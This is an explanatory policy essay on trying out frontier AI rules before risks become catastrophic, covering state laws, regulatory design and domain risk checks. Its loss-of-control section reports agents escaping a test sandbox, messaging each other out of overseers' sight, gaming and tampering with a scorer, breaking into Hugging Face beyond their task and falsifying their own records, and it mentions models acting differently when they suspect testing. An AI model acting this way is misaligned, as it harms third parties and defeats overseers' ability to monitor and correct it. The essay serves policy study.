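# Testing frontier AI rules while the stakes are still low

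## The idea of testing rules while the stakes are low

Testing rules while the stakes are low is a strategy for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which governments try out different rules for the most capable AI models now, while people can still repair the damage when a model or a rule fails. They then settle on the designs that work before AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe. Most of these rules produce information. Transparency duties require a developer to publish how it manages severe risks. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, and incident reporting means telling a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong. Officials can also practise their own part in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an invented emergency.

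The strategy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several US state laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The same laws treat a risk as catastrophic if, roughly, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The rehearsal window is the period in which governments can try rules for frontier models, and correct them, because failures are still repairable. In 2023 the window looked open. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) judged that the models then in use carried risks but did not yet appear to have abilities that severely threatened public safety. It advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. Several generations have come out since, and after the incidents of 2026 people dispute whether the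 stakes are still low.

The strategy rests on five premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Failures are still repairable. When a frontier model malfunctions or someone misuses it, people can recover from the harm and then change the rule that let it through.
2. The rules differ. Governments learn by comparison, so some developers have to work under a different rule from others, or one government has to change its rule over time.
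3. Observers can see the results. A near miss (a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not) teaches a regulator nothing if the developer keeps it quiet.
4. The lessons transfer. What governments learn from weaker AI systems still holds for stronger ones.
5. There is time to converge. Legislatures have to notice which design worked and adopt it before the window closes.

Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and thought them independent, would put the chance that all of them hold at about 33 per cent. But the premises aren't independent. Repairability and transfer also trade off against each other, because milder failures today make it safer to experiment but may be less like the failures the rules finally have to prevent. Testing can still be useful if one premise is false. Officials who have learned to read incident reports keep that skill even if the reporting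 rule itself turns out to be a poor one.

### Why the timing of rules is hard

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could still change its course but knows too little about the eventual harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example, retold by Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but change is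 hard because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and easily and undone with little trouble. He was writing about technologies, but his advice fits rules for new technologies too, because those rules are also decisions made in ignorance.

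Croy pointed out a problem with this. Correctability costs money, and how much of it to buy depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. No one in 1908 could have put a price on monitoring for air pollution. Croy's answer is that knowledge comes by degrees. When people know very little, they should pursue a varied set of options, some of them easy to correct, and narrow the set as their predictions improve. This is close to the strategy of testing rules, and it shows that the strategy needs forecasts, because nobody can decide how long to experiment without estimating how soon failures will stop being repairable.

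Legal scholars have a related worry, which they call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the point where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". According to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the mismatch leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight. This problem is separate from the ignorance Collingridge described, which would remain even if legislatures could act overnight. A legislature might also take years to pass a law after working out what it should say.

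Neither difficulty is insurmountable in every case. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates the conditions for knowing about a risk from the conditions for controlling it, and reviews how the two have combined since the 1970s. In civil aviation and nuclear power, knowledge of rare disasters was poor but control was strong, because the risk sat in relatively few facilities with competent operators, who learned something about larger failures from smaller ones. The article lists AI among the hard cases, which are loosely defined technologies where knowledge and control are both weak. Frontier models fit that description only in part. Few companies can train one, which makes control easier, but once a model is out in the world it can spread quickly, which Anderljung and colleagues counted among the main obstacles to regulating it.

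### "Radical optionality"

In their April essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid over-regulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. Their argument is the best-developed support for the idea of a "rehearsal window", though they don't use the term.

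It starts from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to handle them.
- A technology with that much impact and with military as well as civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
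- Building institutions able to provide the oversight takes years, so a government cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock argue that because transformative AI is possible, governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for it, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. They don't defend the premise that it is possible, leaving that debate for elsewhere. The measures they propose would mostly provide information and skill: transparency and reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at the companies, and expert staff. They say these would barely hinder innovation. By their estimate, one federal reporting rule, which the US government proposed and then abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

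The case for starting early depends most on the claim that preparation takes years. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models and sharing information, and write legal powers that are flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock expect that a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will have missed the chance for a proportionate response. They assert this more than they prove it. Their evidence is strongest on hiring, where private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude and both the US and the EU struggle to fill AI posts.

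Four public bodies already do parts of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, evaluates frontier models and develops voluntary standards. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, and has roughly ten times CAISI's funding. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives the reports of critical safety incidents that frontier developers must file by law.

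Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US government tried to get ahead of home taping, as a rule that aged badly. They argue that the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once, and that the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight. Two cases chosen to make a point are weak evidence. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is a closer example. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, a leading reasoning model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a final run is only part of the cost. Still, California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have updated its own definition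 much faster.

The essay does not fully fit the idea of testing rival rules, because Winter and Bullock would like the state laws harmonised. They call the transparency laws of California and New York a second-best option until there is a single federal set. But they also oppose early and broad preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse a sweeping preemption or put much in its place. That is a reason to keep variation possible, but the case for testing rules depends on a stronger claim, that differences between rules are worth the compliance costs to companies because governments learn from them.

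### Leaving it to the market, or stopping until it is safe

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer want what they call permissionless innovation, in which the government enforces existing law and helps industry write voluntary standards. Their case draws on a real history of harmful regulation. Winter and Bullock accept much of it, including the argument that over-regulating nuclear power led to dirtier air and caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. They reply that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely, so libertarians must be tacitly assuming that AI will never become that powerful. This reply works against someone who grants that transformative AI is possible, but a libertarian who doubts it can hold the position consistently. The comparison also shows only that rules become necessary at some point. Winter and Bullock say that detailed regulation of nuclear weapons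 before anyone was developing them would probably have been foolish.

At the other end, some people appeal to the precautionary principle and would prohibit frontier development, or license it as the US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines, until a developer has shown that its system is safe. The principle's strictest version forbids anything that might endanger the public until its maker proves otherwise. Winter and Bullock reject that version because regulation can also do harm. They consider the catastrophe version more carefully, which holds that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. They call this sound in theory, but argue that authoritarian states would keep building AI and that advanced AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting development may also risk a near-infinite loss.

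Because the calculation can't be settled, the essay relies on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This is its weakest step. The historical record consists of technologies whose failures humanity survived, so it provides little evidence about a technology whose failure humanity might not survive. The disagreement with the precautionary camp comes down to whether anyone would be left to correct the rule after a first catastrophic failure.

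In a shorter version published in July, Bullock (2026) concedes that people who are confident strict regulation would do more good than harm can reasonably ask for it now, but he writes that they should still prefer building capacity to the status quo. He also concedes that he can't promise libertarians that regulators will use new powers only when they should. Critics who want binding rules at once also suspect that a period of testing mainly suits the industry.

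### States as laboratories

Americans who defend trying out different rules usually quote Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and its regulators could refuse one if a town did not need another plant. The majority ruled against the law and held that a state cannot justify infringing a constitutional liberty by calling the infringement an experiment. Brandeis wrote that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

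Brandeis's argument depends on the words "without risk". If Oklahoma had been wrong to require licences for ice plants, some towns would have paid too much for ice, but the legislature could have repealed the requirement and new plants would have opened. Brandeis could recommend the experiment because any damage would have stayed in Oklahoma and ended with the law.

If a rule for frontier AI is too strict, the ice case is a fair guide to what happens. Companies lose time and money until the legislature repeals the rule. Brandeis's picture doesn't cover rules that are too weak, which can let a model do harm that a better rule would have prevented. Amending the law afterwards doesn't undo the harm, and the harm may spread beyond the state, since people use the same models all over the country.

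Legal scholars doubt that states work well as laboratories even for ordinary policy. Golden and Levinson (2024), in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, grant that trials in the states can approximate field experiments, but object that states are seldom isolated enough for a clean comparison and that one state's experiment can harm people who have no vote there. Tyler and Gerken, in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, add that states are short of resources, have misaligned incentives and can free-ride on each other. If one state pays for a careful study of its AI law, the other 49 can use the findings for free, so each has some reason to let another go first.

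Governments have sometimes learned late and still avoided disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that the United States began to clean up cars only after putting millions of polluting ones on the road, and that over the decades the controls roughly kept pace with the growth in traffic. The article calls this a success provided that the environment did not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

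## Checking whether the stakes are still low

Controls on car pollution kept up with the harm because it built up over decades. Governments may have less time to respond to frontier AI, and how much they have depends on the kind of failure. A company can change its passwords and rebuild its network after a break-in, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it spreads. A government that wants to know whether the stakes are still low therefore has to check each domain separately. Four matter most: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control (AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who run them), and AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI.

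For each domain, officials can work through the same questions:

1. If the worst plausible failure happened, could people repair the damage?
2. Can any existing model already do the dangerous thing? Developers test for this with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Tests by outsiders deserve more weight than a developer's own verdict, and tests on old models deserve less.
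3. If a model has the ability, what prevents the harm, and could people still repair the damage if that protection failed?
4. Will models reach the next threshold before the government can change its rules?

As a rough guide, the stakes are still low where no model has the dangerous ability, or where people could repair the damage even with every safeguard off. The time for low-stakes testing is running out where models have the ability and only safeguards, or luck, keep failures small. It is over once a single failure could do catastrophic damage before anyone could stop it.

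### Biological and chemical weapons

The worst failure in this domain is an engineered disease, which people could fight but not undo, so whether the stakes are still low depends on whether models can help someone make one. The best evidence that they could not is a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work. Of those who had AI models, 5.2 per cent finished, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since.

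In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, judged that its new model Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi quotes some of the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams used the model to work on scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders scored their reports. No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the model is saving experts more time than before. The graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's verdict but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it. The complaint is serious because a developer that has not set a number in advance can always judge the latest rise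 too small.

British evidence is similar. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genes, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, nonetheless warned in October that AI could change the biological weapons threat. Sella Nevo, director of the AI security centre at the research organisation RAND, says in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

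Recent events cast some doubt on whether the stakes are still low. In August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that specialised AI models had composed complete virus genomes, 16 of which became working bacteriophages. The Hindustan Times notes that such models can be fairly small, so a law that covers only models above 10^26 operations may miss them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were missing from these chats for 11 months, and that Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict when it disclosed the lapse in August. Anthropic also told CBS News (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*) that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development.

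Thin evidence suggests that there is still time to test rules in this domain while the stakes are low. This is also the domain where learning from real failures would be most dangerous, so a government has to learn from lapses like the missing filters, which did no known harm.

### Cyberattacks

Some models already have dangerous cyber abilities. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", its label for models that can build working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the company's first model at that level. With the right tools and access, a Critical model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un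 AI atât de periculos* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and limited it to vetted security teams.

A developer's own rating could reflect caution or a wish to impress customers, but outside testers have also found large gains. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular compared the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success on hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with Sol to 39 per cent with Astra, though neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class.

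AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and later in 6 of 10. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. In December, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

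AISI gave many caveats for this result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he also called the result a significant step up and urged organisations to review their risk assessments.

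Whether cyber failures stay repairable depends on who controls the models. A company that hosts its model can block users, add filters or switch the model off, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models trail closed ones in cyber by four to seven months, down from six to ten, and that the open models' safeguards are easy to bypass. If the gap held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps, so these dates could be too early.

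Defenders gain from the same abilities. A Mozilla engineer said that each round of work with Anthropic's models this year had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). That helps organisations that install updates quickly, but many don't. The period of low stakes is getting shorter in cyber and will probably end there first. For now, the stakes in cyber remain low in large part because access to the models is restricted.

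### Loss of control: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, each published an account in August.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It had removed the usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from other agents. But the agents could install software through a shared internal package store, and they used it to get out.

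There had been warnings for two months. OpenAI traces them back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run needed files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the store, and left a file behind. Within a week other agents were leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this around the time it happened. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store out. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the store, took it offline and closed the holes that had been found. When it resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

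On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the same thing happened on a larger scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a new way to use the store as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Typically they had been trying to cheat on a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the code that counts as proof of success. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, so hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. One such effort led them to attack Hugging Face, where they expected to find useful material. About 700 agents took part, and transcripts show that some joined after recognising that the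 attack was outside their assigned task. METR concluded that the main aim was to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

The agents used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran their first commands there on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials and a limited amount of internal data. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with safeguards, also took part.

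Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI prompted an investigation. The next day, investigators linked that activity to the intrusion, nine days after the first commands ran at Hugging Face and 73 days after the first warning sign. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It rebuilt the affected systems and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model.

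People did repair the damage, so on the first of the four questions the attack is evidence that the window is still open. The answer to the third question is worse. OpenAI's containment had failed, and its staff had let earlier alerts pass. The harm stayed small partly because the agents were pursuing a trivial goal and because many of their runs ended on 12 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack. Agents with a more destructive aim and the same access could have done far more. In its defence, OpenAI points out that the models were running without its production safeguards, and argues that its production monitoring would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products it sells, but the model that did most of the damage was unreleased, and a rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would not have covered it.

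Outsiders know a good deal about this event because OpenAI gave investigators limited access. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had managed to falsify small parts. OpenAI could redact anything not yet public. METR also admits it kept in mind while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

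People disagree about how to interpret the attack. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to the European Council in which several civil society groups argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's models have broken into outside organisations during tests too.

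The evidence on newer models is more reassuring in one respect. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test. Anthropic still rates the risk from unsafe behaviour as low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is the right distinction here, and judges that safeguards would probably limit both. For loss of control, the period in which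 the stakes are low is getting shorter. Developers are learning to contain their agents, but containment failed in July, and luck did a lot to limit the harm.

### Has anything met the legal measure of catastrophe?

As of December 2026, no known AI incident has exceeded the state laws' threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes losses near $1 billion. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats that event as still to come and makes nine predictions about how it might happen.

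Counting the harm done so far is the simplest way to check whether the stakes are still low, but it can't show that the low-stakes window is safe to rely on. The count leaves out attacks that stop by chance before they do any harm. Cyber losses are also hard to add up, because they are spread across many firms and some don't report them. And the laws are about the risk of a serious incident, which can be high for years before one occurs. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi (2026) says that frontier AI risks that were hypothetical a year earlier have become serious, documented concerns, and expects incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

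### AI doing AI research

Although faster AI research doesn't injure anyone directly, it matters because it leaves less time before the stakes rise in every other domain. It also matters because AI systems might eventually build their own successors with little human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's threshold is roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress because of AI, and the company's position is that this hasn't happened. METR tested that position in an 11-week investigation from inside the company. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most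 of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants.

Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If AI caused between half and all of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it multiplied the pace by about 1.45 to 1.9, which is less than two. But the upper part of METR's interval is well over two, and the old rate already included some help from AI. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". thezvi also rejects Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more moderate. It agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe,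 but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Benchmark scores measure research progress only indirectly. Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but these were informal polls, and a twelvefold gain is hard to reconcile with a research pace that has only about doubled, unless other parts of the work are slowing it down. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it removed information that could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave governments unable to check the most important number in this domain. The time left to test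 rules while the stakes are low is shrinking, and there may be less of it than Anthropic's own verdict implies.

### Lawmaking against capability growth

We can make a rough calculation for the fourth question, whether rules can change in time. METR measures a model's task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, and puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A doubling every four months is a reasonable working figure.

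Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, and the audits it requires begin 17.9 months later, on 1 January 2028. If the trend holds, the length of the tasks that models can handle will double nearly 4.5 times in that period, so the first auditors will examine models that handle tasks about 22 times as long as models could when the governor signed. The table gives the same calculation for New York and California, with the slower and faster trends for comparison.

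| Law | Signed | Date it waits for | Months | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | September 2025 | Duties begin, January 2026 | 3.1 | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025 | Duties begin, January 2027 | 12.4 | 3.4-fold | 8.6-fold | 11-fold |
| Illinois | July 2026 | Audits begin, January 2028 | 17.9 | 5.9-fold | 22-fold | 31-fold |

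The Illinois row differs from the others because its date is for audits, which need an audit profession and standards, while the other dates are for a law's first duties. California shows that a legislature can keep the gap short if it requires only what companies can produce quickly.

Testing rules takes longer than any of these gaps, because lawmakers also have to see results and act on them. If Illinois wanted one year of audits before amending its law, it could not start amending until January 2029, 30 months after the signing. That is 7.5 doublings, or about a 180-fold increase. A legislature that plans to learn from audits therefore needs either faster feedback, such as incident reports, or an agency that can adjust the details without a new law.

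The task horizon is a rough proxy for danger, since a task's length doesn't determine how harmful it is. METR builds it mostly from software tasks, so it has little bearing on whether someone can grow a virus. METR measures it at a 50% success rate, which is plenty for a hacker who can easily retry but poor for anyone whose failed attempt would be noticed or have serious consequences. Danger also depends on safeguards and training. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, the newest model was among the most capable and the least likely to escape.

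Danger can also rise in jumps while the horizon grows smoothly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on AISI's hardened network, and the next model succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's own ratings offer a check that doesn't rely on horizons, and in cyber they went from High to Critical in seven months. New York's law was signed before either rating and was still four months from taking effect when the Critical rating came.

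## Choosing which rules to vary and how to compare them

Frontier models may improve a lot in the time a legislature takes to try a rule, see the results and amend it. Lawmakers will get few attempts, so they need trials that can give clear answers. California's lawmakers intended from the start to learn from SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. In their Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, in which lawmakers can act too early or too late. The law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives officials ways to check.

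California's records will show what developers did under SB 53, but lawmakers need a comparison to learn what the same developers would have done under a different law.

### Ways to try out a rule

A pilot applies a rule to a few volunteers for a limited time before it becomes mandatory. It is good at revealing practical details, such as which documents an inspector needs and how long they take to read. METR's investigations inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were in effect pilots of outside inspection. The investigators at OpenAI could not read all the transcripts themselves, which is useful to know before writing an inspection rule. But volunteers are a poor guide to how reluctant companies will behave, because a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

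A regulatory sandbox suspends an existing rule for a company that accepts supervision in return. Utah has had one for AI since March 2024, when its AI Policy Act created an Office of AI Policy that can temporarily waive particular laws. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) describes the case of Doctronic, which makes an AI tool that reviews prescription refill requests, a decision Utah normally reserves for doctors. The office exempted the company from the licensing rules for one year, for refills of 192 low-risk drugs. Patients still need a doctor for a new prescription, and privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply.

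The trial looks well designed, since the office relaxed one rule and can judge the tool against doctors' own refill decisions. But the Foundation's account gives no error rates, so Utah's record so far is evidence that a state can set up a sandbox, and little evidence of what a state learns from one. The Foundation also worries that waivers for named companies invite favouritism and take too much paperwork to use widely. It would like Utah to move to waivers that any company can earn by meeting a performance benchmark.

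Sandboxes suit frontier models less well than medicine because they work by lifting rules, and frontier developers face few rules. A state could still excuse a developer from a paperwork duty if it accepts something more demanding, such as inspectors with live access to its internal tests.

A safe harbour treats a company as compliant if it meets another standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains one. A developer may satisfy the Act by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated, provided that law or document requires equivalent incident reports and outside audits. Congress has not yet passed such a law. If it did, officials could see which route developers chose. Those choices would be better evidence about the cost of complying with each than what companies claim while lobbying. They would be weak evidence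 about safety, because the companies that chose one route would probably differ from those that chose the other.

Staged start dates let officials compare the same companies before and after a duty begins. Illinois requires large frontier developers to register from January 2027 but delays its audits until January 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare. It also gives researchers a year to measure how developers behave without audits, but only if the researchers start measuring before the audits begin.

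Sunset clauses and mandatory reviews both prompt lawmakers to revisit a rule. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless its supporters persuade the legislature to renew it. This suits details that are likely to become outdated, like the 10^26 computing threshold. But companies may do the minimum and wait for the rule to expire, in which case a trial mostly measures their willingness to wait. A mandatory review only requires officials to report on the law by a certain date. Legislators can ignore the report, so a review is easier on companies but more likely to have no effect. Both depend on evidence that someone has to collect beforehand.

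### Where the laws differ now

Differences between jurisdictions already exist, so nobody has to set them up. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The table compares the three laws with the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

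| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | EU (AI Act, general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
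| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and can write rules | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
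| Outside audit | SB 53 requires none | None required | Yearly | The Act requires none; a voluntary code of practice provides for independent outside evaluations |
| Built-in review | Yearly from January 2027: state agencies report on incidents and on whether the law's definitions need updating | From January 2028: the new office reports and may recommend changes | Yearly from January 2029: the state emergency agency reports and may recommend changes | The Act as adopted requires a Commission review by August 2029, then every four years |

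The three state columns are nearly identical. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the laws very similar in scope and substance, with the Illinois audits as the prominent exception. According to *The New Frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, New York's law differed from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties until Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026. IAPP calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", named after California's capital. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws look like an intentionally coordinated set.

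When states copy each other's rules, companies avoid a patchwork of duties, but the states also copy any mistakes. All three states define a frontier model by the same amount of computing, so if small biology models turn out to be the dangerous ones, comparing the states won't reveal the mistake. The legal scholar Noam Kolt recommends that governments treat AI rules like an investment portfolio, with diverse and uncorrelated strategies, so that one wrong assumption doesn't make all of them fail. By that standard, the three states have only one strategy. The EU provides more variety because it has a lower computing threshold and much larger penalties.

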